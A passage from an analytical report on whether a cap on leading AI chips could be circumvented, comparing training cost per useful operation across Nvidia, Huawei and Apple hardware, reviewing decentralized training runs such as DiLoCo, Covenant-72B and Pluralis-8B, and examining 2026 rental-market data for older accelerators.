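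Mixing hardware has drawbacks, though. Gholipour and colleagues point out that a few very long attempts can hold up a whole step, and slow chips would prolong them. The same token can also get different probabilities under different software or number formats, which distorts the updates. How much this matters for a cap depends on the developer's mix of work. If reinforcement learning took half of a developer's chip time (an invented figure) and rollouts took 70% of that, weak chips could take over work that now uses 35% of the total. The developer would still need a tightly linked cluster for the rest.

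### Could chips without HBM be better at pretraining?

Decode needs memory bandwidth far more than pretraining does, so a chip without HBM might suit pretraining better than decode. Chip designers already match memory to the workload within inference. For example, Huawei makes one version of its Ascend 950 with slower memory for prefill and another with HBM for decode, according to Epoch AI.

Under the roofline model, a chip with an H100's arithmetic speed and an RTX 4090's memory bandwidth would need about 990 operations per byte to reach its peak. The largest multiplications in Llama 3 70B, on a batch of 8,192 tokens, perform about 3,600 operations per byte. Some smaller parts of training, such as the optimizer's update, do little arithmetic per byte and would run more slowly, but the chip could still spend most of its time near its peak. In decode for a single user, it would be no faster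 than the RTX 4090.

Whatever its memory bandwidth, the imagined chip would still need enough memory to hold its share of the model, and links comparable to an H100's. A gaming card would remain unsuitable, mainly because its links are too slow. A purpose-built accelerator with ordinary memory and fast links could be a substitute for pretraining, although its owner would need other chips for rollouts.

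Software could also be an obstacle to training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. Epoch AI presents this as a sign that Huawei's software is immature. Huawei's leading chip at the time had HBM, so the failure is not evidence against training without it.

A cap would have to account for such a chip. Inspectors who looked for large HBM capacity, as Scher and colleagues suggest, could miss it.

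## Measured cost of a useful training operation, chip by chip

In late 2026, an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, costs about 15% as much as a B200, one of its leading accelerators, and has about 9% of the B200's arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision. The gaming card therefore costs about 1.7 times as much per unit of speed. A fuller comparison would also include electricity, the server around the chip, how long the chip lasts and how much of its peak speed a training run uses.

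### The formula

The cost of one effective training FLOP, meaning an operation that contributes to training a model, is the chip's hourly cost divided by its useful operations per hour:

cost per effective FLOP = ((*P* + *S*) / *T* + *W* × *r*) / (3,600 × *F* × *U*)

- *P* is the price of the chip, and *S* is its share of the server and networking.
- *T* is its working life in hours.
- *W* is its power draw in kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.
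- *r* is the price of electricity and hosting per kilowatt-hour. Hosting means the building, cooling equipment and staff.
- *F* is peak FLOP/s and *U* is utilization.

The calculations below use round assumptions for everything except the chip. The server and networking add 30% to the chip's current price, except for the Apple desktop, which is already a complete computer. The chip runs continuously for four years, or 35,040 hours, and is then worth nothing. Total power use, including the server and cooling, is 1.5 times the chip's rated power. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and hosting adds 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilization is 40%, in line with the 38–43% that Meta measured when it trained Llama 3 405B on thousands of H100s.

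| Step | B200 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $43,860 | $6,599 |
| Server and networking | $13,158 | $1,980 |
| Purchase cost per hour | $1.627 | $0.245 |
| Electricity and hosting per hour | $0.300 | $0.173 |
| Total per hour | $1.927 | $0.417 |
| Useful operations per hour | 3.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.30 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Cost per 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations | $0.59 | $1.38 |

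The gaming card therefore costs 2.3 times as much per useful operation as the B200, even if both reach the same fraction of their peak speed.

### Prices and speeds

The B200, H100 and A100 prices come from Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, an undated page from an AI hardware marketplace. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card built on the same silicon as the RTX 5090, with three times the memory. Nvidia raised the card's price to $16,000 in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*. The RTX 5090 price is the retailer Newegg's lowest in mid-November, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

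| Chip | Price | Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power with server (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $43,860 (undated) | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.50 |
| H100 | $25,860 (undated) | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.05 |
| A100 | $9,490 (undated) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 (Aug 2026) | 504 | 96 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| RTX 5090 | $6,599 (Nov 2026) | 210 | 32 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
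| RTX 4090 | $3,000 (assumed) | 165 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| RTX 4090 with 48GB | $4,500 (assumed) | 165 | 48 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Ascend 910C | $20,000 (assumed) | 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 1.46 |
| Ascend 950DT | $20,000 (assumed) | 500 (assumed) | 144 | 4.0 | 1.46 (assumed) |
| Apple M3 Ultra desktop | $5,499 (2025 launch) | 28 (estimated) | 96 | 0.8 | 0.30 (assumed) |

The Ascend 910C's power is the exception to the 1.5 rule. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 559 kilowatts for a complete system of 384 chips, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip. The system needs 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's equivalent.

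Advertised speeds are often far higher than those in the table. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, sixteen times the figure used here. Three things account for the whole difference:

- **Sparsity doubles the figure.** The chip can skip multiplications by zero if half the numbers in a grid are zeros in a set pattern. Ordinary training does not produce such grids.
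- **4-bit precision multiplies it by four.** Most training still uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for much of the work.
- **Low-precision accumulation doubles it again.** A chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Training usually needs a 32-bit running total to avoid rounding errors, and Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed in that mode.

Nvidia does not apply the last restriction to the RTX PRO 6000, which is the main reason that card trains 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5090. It also costs 2.4 times as much, so the two cards offer the same peak speed per dollar.

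Lower precision also speeds up training by less than the increase in peak throughput. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles a chip's peak, but *LLMQ* (2025), a training program for gaming cards, ran only about 50% faster on its larger models because part of the work stayed at 16 bits.

### Results

The Ascend and Apple chips get a lower utilization, 30%, because their training software is less mature. The last column shows how much the B200's price would have to rise for each substitute to match its cost per useful operation, with all other prices and costs unchanged.

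| Chip | Peak per $1,000 (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) | Assumed utilization | Cost per 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations | B200 price rise to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 51 | 182 | 40% | $0.59 | – |
| H100 | 38 | 130 | 40% | $0.82 | 58% |
| RTX 4090 | 55 | 336 | 40% | $1.04 | 114% |
| A100 | 33 | 215 | 40% | $1.05 | 118% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 112 | 40% | $1.07 | 122% |
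| Ascend 910C | 39 | 160 | 30% | $1.23 | 164% |
| RTX 4090 with 48GB | 37 | 224 | 40% | $1.27 | 175% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 272 | 40% | $1.38 | 204% |
| Ascend 950DT | 25 | 200 | 30% | $1.91 | 341% |
| Apple M3 Ultra desktop | 5 | 149 | 30% | $7.17 | 1,700% |

The B200 is the cheapest, and the Apple desktop is the most expensive by a wide margin. Apple began adding matrix circuits to its graphics cores with the M5 in late 2025, so a newer desktop chip should do better. The six chips between $1.04 and $1.38 are too close to rank with confidence because three of their prices are assumed.

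Rental prices provide a partial check on the 25 cents an hour used above for the RTX 4090. The server in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) had eight of these cards and rented for $2.32 an hour, or 29 cents per card. A server with eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, cost $8.16 an hour. RoundPipe trained every model tested more cheaply on the gaming cards than any system did on the A800s. It keeps most of the data it needs for training in the server's ordinary memory, about 20 bytes for each parameter, which adds to the cost during a memory shortage.

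Huawei's Ascend 950DT is newer than the Ascend 910C but slower at 16 bits, because Huawei gave it smaller dies and designed it for lower precision. The 950DT reaches 1,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, while the 910C does not natively support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Epoch AI compared the 950DT with Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit precision. The B300 costs about $40,000 and peaks at 13,500 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.34 trillion per dollar. The 950DT provides 0.10 trillion per dollar at $20,000, a price Epoch AI assumed because no authoritative one exists. The B300 therefore offers 3.4 times as much compute per dollar at 4-bit precision, but only a little over twice as much at 16-bit. Memory bandwidth matters most for decode, and the two chips tie there at 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar. Several substitutes in the table, including the A100 and both gaming cards, beat the B200 on bandwidth per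 dollar, so a buyer who wants to run models could switch well before one who wants to train them.

### What changes the ranking

| Cost per 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations | Base case | Electricity at 20 cents | Two-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $0.59 | $0.65 | $1.10 | $0.43 |
| H100 | $0.82 | $0.91 | $1.49 | $0.60 |
| RTX 4090 | $1.04 | $1.38 | $1.51 | $0.88 |
| A100 | $1.05 | $1.21 | $1.83 | $0.79 |
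| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.07 | $1.21 | $1.88 | $0.79 |
| Ascend 910C | $1.23 | $1.43 | $2.11 | $0.93 |
| RTX 5090 | $1.38 | $1.73 | $2.19 | $1.11 |

Electricity and hosting make up 55% of the RTX 4090's hourly cost but only 16% of the B200's. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 4090 therefore becomes more expensive per useful operation than the A100 and the RTX PRO 6000. At 4 cents, the Ascend 910C's cost falls only from $1.23 to $1.16, a smaller drop than its reputation for inefficiency might suggest.

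Working life has the opposite effect, because a short life raises costs most for expensive chips. If every chip lasted two years, the RTX 4090 would nearly match the H100 on cost. The right lifetime to assume is disputed. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts used to criticize cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, because they expected newer models to make old ones nearly worthless.

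The market has since moved in the opposite direction. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian news report on figures from the data company Silicon Data, put the B200's resale value in September at 158% of its launch price. The H100 had lost less than half its value in four years, and the A100, nearly seven years old, still sold for about a quarter of its original price. Owners who can resell their chips therefore have a much lower cost than the table implies. If an H100 bought today were still worth half its price after four years, its cost would fall from $0.82 to $0.56. A cap would probably strengthen this effect by keeping new chips from pushing down the value of old ones.

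Utilization can change a chip's cost per operation more than either of these. *Puro-2B* (2026) trained a small language model on a cluster of RTX 5090s and measured a utilization of about 73%, counting each operation against the peak for its precision. At that rate, an RTX 5090 would cost $0.76 per 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than an H100 at 40%. But this compares a small model with a frontier-scale run. If the B200 also reached 73% on the small model, the cost gap between it and the RTX 5090 would be as wide as before.

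High utilization is also easier to reach on slow chips. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) reports nearly 93% utilization on sixteen H20s, chips that Nvidia slowed down for sale in China. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so it seldom waits for data. Even at 93%, each H20 did only about a third of the useful work of an H100 at 40%.

For a large model, however, the gaming cards' slow links make them much more expensive per useful operation than the B200. In the earlier example of 6,000 RTX 4090s training a model with 70 billion parameters, the cards sat idle for 87% of each step. At 13% utilization, an RTX 4090 costs $3.19 per 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the B200's price would have to rise nearly eightfold for the two to cost the same per operation.

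The comparison also depends on uncertain prices for used chips. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, Harrison's blog post for a hardware reseller, gives $15,000–20,000 for used H100-class chips. At $15,000, the H100's cost is $0.54, already lower than the B200's. In October a vendor listed 9,600 used A100s with their servers for about $60 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. At that price, $6,250 per chip, the A100's cost would fall to $0.66, and it would match the B200's if B200 prices rose by only 18%. Both figures are asking prices or hearsay, not records of completed sales.

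### How far the capped chip's price must rise

Taken at face value, the results table implies that a cap that doubled the B200's price would make H100s worth seeking out but leave gaming cards slightly too expensive for training. If the price tripled, the Ascend 910C and nearly all the Nvidia substitutes would be cheaper than the B200.

But substitutes also become more expensive in a shortage. At its list price of about $2,000, the RTX 5090 would cost $0.82 per 10<sup>18</sup> operations and break even if the B200's price rose 58%. At $6,599, it would break even only if the B200's price rose 204%. The RTX PRO 6000 rose from $7,600 on pre-order to $16,000 in about a year and a half. Both cards' prices have risen proportionally more than the B200's has since its launch, so the 2026 shortage has made them worse substitutes for training. TechSpot attributes the increases largely to expensive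 memory. A cap that freed memory for other products could reduce that effect.

*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. A rise of that size would push the B200 past the break-even point of every chip in the table except the Apple desktop. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that Chinese buyers had turned to gaming cards and older accelerators, and had bid the price of A100 servers up to $82,000. Some of the premium in China covers the risks of smuggling, which a cap on production would not create in the same way.

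### Availability, software and failures

The price of one card is a poor guide to the price of 100,000. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 B200s would take about 107,000 RTX 5090s. In September 2026, the card disappeared from American online shops and resellers asked as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. One buyer seeking that many cards would push the price up further.

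The table also leaves out the cost of the engineers who make unfamiliar hardware work. That cost is roughly fixed, so a company with 50,000 chips pays less per chip than a laboratory with 50. Good software can improve performance more than a better chip can. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the serving software on the same Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. That test measured inference, but software affects training in the same way, by determining how long the chips wait for one another.

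Clusters with more chips have more failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average (an invented rate), a cluster of 10,000 B200s would lose five or six chips a day, and a cluster of 107,000 gaming cards would lose about 59. In a synchronized training run, each failure can stop all the other chips until the operator replaces the failed one or restarts without it. *Puro-2B* notes that engineers generally expect data-centre chips to be more stable than gaming cards, in which case the real difference would be larger.

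## Experiments: training large models over slow links and on consumer cards

Since 2023, several groups have trained language models on chips connected only by internet links thousands of times slower than those in a data centre. The largest of these training runs used data-centre chips, and the largest that relied mainly on gaming and workstation cards used about a fifteenth as much computation.

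### Sharing updates less often

Most of these runs build on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. Instead of having all chips combine their gradients at every step, DiLoCo lets each site work alone for long stretches:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, typically 30 to 500.
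3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved and shares the changes.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and start again from there.

With eight sites, Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for home connections. At that speed, a site training a model with 10 billion parameters needs nearly three hours for each exchange, which moves about 640 gigabits at 32-bit precision.

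| How often the sites share | Precision of the shared numbers | Transfer time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 32 bits | 3 hours |
| Every 100 steps | 32 bits | 107 seconds |
| Every 100 steps | 8 bits | 27 seconds |
| Every 100 steps | 4 bits | 13 seconds |

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) uses 4-bit numbers and sends different parts of the model at different times, so the chips can keep training during the transfer. A later variant, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, making the message 146 times smaller than the full set at 32 bits. Each training site saves most of what it left out and adds it to later rounds.

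### The main pretraining runs

The FLOP totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B below assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Chips | Link speed (megabits per second) | Time chips were busy | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 112 H100s | About 320 (implied) | 82% | – |
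| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Not reported | – | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Up to 20 servers, each with eight B200s | 500 down, 110 up | 94.5% | 22% (calculated) |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Mostly gaming and workstation cards | 703 down (median contributor) | 54% | 24% |

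INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that models can be trained over slow links, but both used chips that a cap would cover. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared the first three models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in ordinary clusters in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much training compute, but its training text came from newer and better-filtered collections, which could have raised its scores and hidden a loss in quality from the training method.

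The two earlier models did worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, compared with 41.7% for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing, and scored below Llama 2 7B on all seven tests despite using more than three times the compute. Some of that gap may come from Consilience's training text, which included computer code and many languages.

Covenant-72B's chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, but their utilization was much lower. In each 20-minute round, a server trained on 30 batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long. That took about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or 22% of what eight B200s could do at peak speed in a full round, including the pause to communicate. Meta reached 38–43% utilization with Llama 3 405B.

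The reported pause of 70 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and each server downloads updates from up to 19 others. At 500 megabits per second, downloading 19 updates would take about ten minutes. The figures would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster than stated.

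### A run on gaming and workstation cards

Volunteers had trained models on consumer hardware before. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that finished a training run in 22 days, whereas a server with eight V100s, Nvidia's 2017 data-centre chip, would have taken more than three months. Pluralis-8B was a much larger attempt. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran for 40 days in May and June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens.

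Contributors brought 330 machines during the run, with about 60 connected at once. Of the machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. All of these cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which would not fit on one of these cards during training. Pluralis therefore split the model into seven stages of four to six layers each, with one stage on each machine. Each batch of text passes through the stages in order, so the machines must constantly send each other intermediate results. For one text of 4,096 tokens, these results total 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that a hundredth of this data was enough to reconstruct the rest.

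Several machines held copies of the same stage. To keep the copies similar, the machines averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued. Each computer kept the optimizer state in RAM, so contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of RAM and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of peak speed, this was 63% of the throughput of an ordinary H100 cluster training a model of similar size. At the run's 24% utilization, an RTX 5090 would cost about $2.28 per 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations under the previous section's assumptions. The B200's price would have to more than quadruple to match that cost.

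Pluralis-8B was trained on more than volunteers' gaming computers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself on cloud machines, which supplied 30% of the pooled computing speed, and it also provided some machines for the middle stages. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of system memory, so many of the contributed machines were probably servers.

Its training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed slightly above that of a reference run in an ordinary cluster. But the reference run covered less than half of the training. It also used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not any drop in quality from compression.

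### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, needs far less computing than pretraining. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model on 14.8 billion tokens, 1.3% as many as it used for pretraining. A single server with eight B200s could do that in about 17 days at the speed the servers reached in pretraining, so a developer who has one has little reason to spread the work over the internet. Fine-tuning can still be done over slow links. Epoch AI cites experiments that used compressed updates to fine-tune models of up to 20 billion parameters.

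Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, since generating rollouts doesn't require fast links. INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in 2025, is the largest decentralized example that Epoch AI found. More than 800 machines generated rollouts for a model with 32 billion parameters, while separate machines updated it.

The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those training the model. The ratio was this high partly because the developers discarded every group of attempts with identical scores, since the model can't learn from such groups. INTELLECT-2 supports the earlier argument that weaker chips could take over rollouts, although Epoch AI does not break down the 800 machines by type. Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in an ordinary cluster.

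### How far decentralized training could scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 1,000 times less than its estimate for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The training compute for Covenant-72B falls within that range, and that for Pluralis-8B falls below it. Developers of frontier models rarely publish how much compute they use, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

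One large centralized run of 2026 does have a public compute figure. In August, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a sparse model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest run ever conducted in the open. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a planned total of 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over three months on 11 Nvidia racks holding 792 chips. That is almost six times the compute of Covenant-72B and 88 times that of Pluralis-8B, though Marin is itself well short of the frontier.

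Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth will not limit decentralized training soon, because developers have yet to combine all the known ways of reducing traffic. It sees the supply of computing power as the main constraint. Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts that they will, and uses two earlier networks to judge how large such a project could become:

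- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin mining** uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Epoch AI still thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

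The Bitcoin figure assumes that buyers can get leading-edge chips, which a cap would prevent. At the November price, $30 billion would buy about 3.5 million RTX 5090s with their servers. At Pluralis-8B's utilization, they would do about half as much computing in 100 days. An order that large would push up the price, though.

Large AI companies are also starting to connect distant sites, in their case because their largest clusters are outgrowing what one site can power and cool (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. These projects would link huge groups of leading-edge chips over fast dedicated lines, so they add nothing to uncapped capacity.

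### From small runs to frontier models

Matching Marin's compute in 90 days with RTX 5090s would take about 6,800 cards at Pluralis-8B's utilization. Together, those cards would have 36 times the peak speed of the pool that trained Pluralis-8B. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 250,000 cards under the same assumptions.

Memory would be the first difficulty. At 12 bytes per parameter, Marin's model needs 6.4 terabytes during training, so a single copy would fill about 200 RTX 5090s. Dividing the layers into stages on different cards solves this, and in one respect it becomes more efficient as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so each card has more to do during a transfer. However, a larger model also needs more stages, and each additional stage adds a trip across the internet for every batch.

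Pluralis largely kept slow machines from holding up the run by sending more work to faster ones. In a test with a model of about a billion parameters, training proceeded normally when the fastest machines processed ten times as much as the slowest. Machines with the slowest response times still completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the fastest, partly because of the delay and partly because they tended to have weaker cards. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference.

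Machines also left often. Pluralis counted 607 departures, so a contributed machine stayed for about three and a half days on average. By comparison, Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one per chip every six years. Pluralis-8B recovered even when many contributors left at once, because other machines held copies of the same stages. In the smaller tests, learning slowed markedly once fewer than about 85% of machines completed each round of averaging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also reports that dense and sparse models trained through continuous hardware failures reached quality comparable to ordinary training.

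Increasing the number of copies is harder, because the weights of copies that train separately diverge. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, whereas the original DiLoCo experiments showed no loss with eight sites. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralized run.

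No one has tested anything close to that. Covenant-72B averaged updates from at most 20 copies of its model, INTELLECT-1 from about 14, and Pluralis-8B kept about 16 copies of most stages. Pluralis could have sped up the run by adding machines to its slowest stage, but it chose not to because it expected the extra copies to slow learning enough to outweigh the added speed.

If 6,800 gaming cards each held one layer of a 100-layer model, they would form 68 copies of the model. At Epoch AI's rate, the run would need about 2.3 times the compute of a centralized one. Supplying the extra compute in the same 90 days would take more cards, which would add more copies and increase the penalty again.

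## Market evidence: older data-centre chips in the 2026 shortage

In early 2026, customers wanted to rent more AI accelerators than cloud companies had, and many settled for older ones. Hourly H100 rentals had sold out by February, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Accelerators normally get cheaper to rent as they age, yet SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 leases at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. The shortage offers evidence on how buyers and owners treat old chips when new ones are scarce, although it did not test a cap, since no government had limited production.

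### Rental prices

Several companies publish rental prices, using different methods. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contracts. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing, tracks completed rentals. AIMultiple publishes median prices for on-demand rental, which is by the hour and without a contract.

Ornn's spring figures below, for the B200's price and its premium over the H200, come from the investor Tunguz. The August and September figures come from a Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and the December figure comes from a Chinese one, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

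| Date in 2026 | Index | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | – | $1.50–2.05 | – | – |
| Early March | Ornn | – | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| April | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | – | $2.10–2.70 | – | – |
| Late April | Ornn | – | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| Early August | Ornn | – | $2.69 | – | – |
| 7 September | Ornn | – | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
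| November | AIMultiple, on-demand median | $1.94 | $3.92 | $4.61 | – |
| Early December | Ornn | – | – | – | $8.92 |

Two indexes can give very different prices for the same chip in the same week. In mid-October, one put the H100 at $2.74 an hour and another at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure came from completed rentals at specialist cloud companies and gave more weight to large deals, which usually get a discount. The higher figure was the median of 36 advertised rates, and customers may not pay the advertised rate.

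Advertised prices also lag demand. A cloud company typically sets an hourly price and keeps it for months, so when demand rises, its chips sell out before the price changes. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which gives extra weight to the largest clouds, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 for the H100 from January to March, while the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose by about a third. For the B200 in April, the composite was $3.68 and Ornn's index reached $4.95. Changes within one index are therefore more reliable than comparisons between two.

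### How far demand reached the A100

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn, 2026) reports that the share of on-demand A100s, an older chip, that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90% between 1 March and 1 September. Cloud companies also listed 13% more A100s for rent, and the hourly price rose by 20%. Ornn sells price data, so it benefits from interest in this market, but the figures are specific enough for a competitor to check.

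Together, the two increases mean that customers were renting about 37% more on-demand A100s in September than in March. A 37% rise in quantity for a 20% rise in price implies a supply elasticity of nearly 2, the value in the high-leakage case of the timber formula. Supply probably could not keep responding this strongly, because more than half of the increase came from chips that had been idle, and with 90% already rented, renting out the rest would add only another 11%. Some of the newly listed A100s may also have come off long contracts, in which case they were already doing AI work.

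The A100's rental price rose far less than those of newer chips. On Ornn's index, the B200's rent nearly tripled over roughly the same six months and the H200's more than doubled. If the A100 were a close substitute for the B200, buyers priced out of the B200 would have bid up the A100's rent by much more than 20%. Idle A100s met some of the extra demand at first, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many B200 customers had no use for an A100 at any likely price. The H200 is only one generation older than the B200, and its rent followed the B200's much more closely.

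Ornn argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give old chips suitable work, but it does not establish why customers rented more A100s. It compares the cost of producing a million output tokens with two of these models. The costs below assume that the chips are rented and never idle.

| Model | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.16 |
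| gpt-oss-120b (sparse, 5.1 billion active parameters) | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.15 |

On the sparse model, the A100 produced tokens for less than half the H100's cost. But the two results came from different outside tests with different serving setups, and Ornn estimated the A100's cost for Llama 2 instead of measuring it.

The chips' specifications suggest that the different setups explain much of the gap. The A100 has 60% of the H100's memory bandwidth and a third of its arithmetic speed, so with the same software it should produce at most about 60% as many tokens. To reach Ornn's ratio, it would have to rent for about a quarter of the H100's price, but AIMultiple's November medians put its rent at half. At AIMultiple's rents, the A100 would be about 17% cheaper than the H100 for decode limited by memory bandwidth, and 57% more expensive per unit of arithmetic speed. It would still be a good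 chip for small sparse models but a poor one for training.

The advantage also depends on the size of the model. A single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold gpt-oss-120b. SemiAnalysis said in the spring that large sparse models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, which link 72 chips. It also said that H100s could still offer the best value for training. An operator with a rack of A100s could therefore take over small-model work from newer chips more easily than it could serve the largest models.

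### Contracts for ageing chips

In August, the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that prices for older chips were at or above what they had been years ago, according to *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware).

The contract is relevant to a dispute over how long accelerators last. The investor Michael Burry had accused large cloud companies of understating their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming that chips last five or six years, and an unnamed Google engineer had estimated in 2024 that a data-centre chip lasts one to three years. CoreWeave owns many older chips and gains if investors expect them to last, but a signed contract is better evidence than a forecast, and this one extends well beyond the lifetimes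 that Burry considered too long. The contract does not show how many of the A100s made in 2020 will still be working in 2029.

Ornn's estimates of long-term rents fit the same pattern. Its analysts price a five-year A100 lease at 80% of the one-month rate, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. However, nobody has offered to trade at these prices. The A100's percentage may also be high partly because the shortage raised its rent so little, whereas the B200's rent has much further to fall.

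### The surplus of late November

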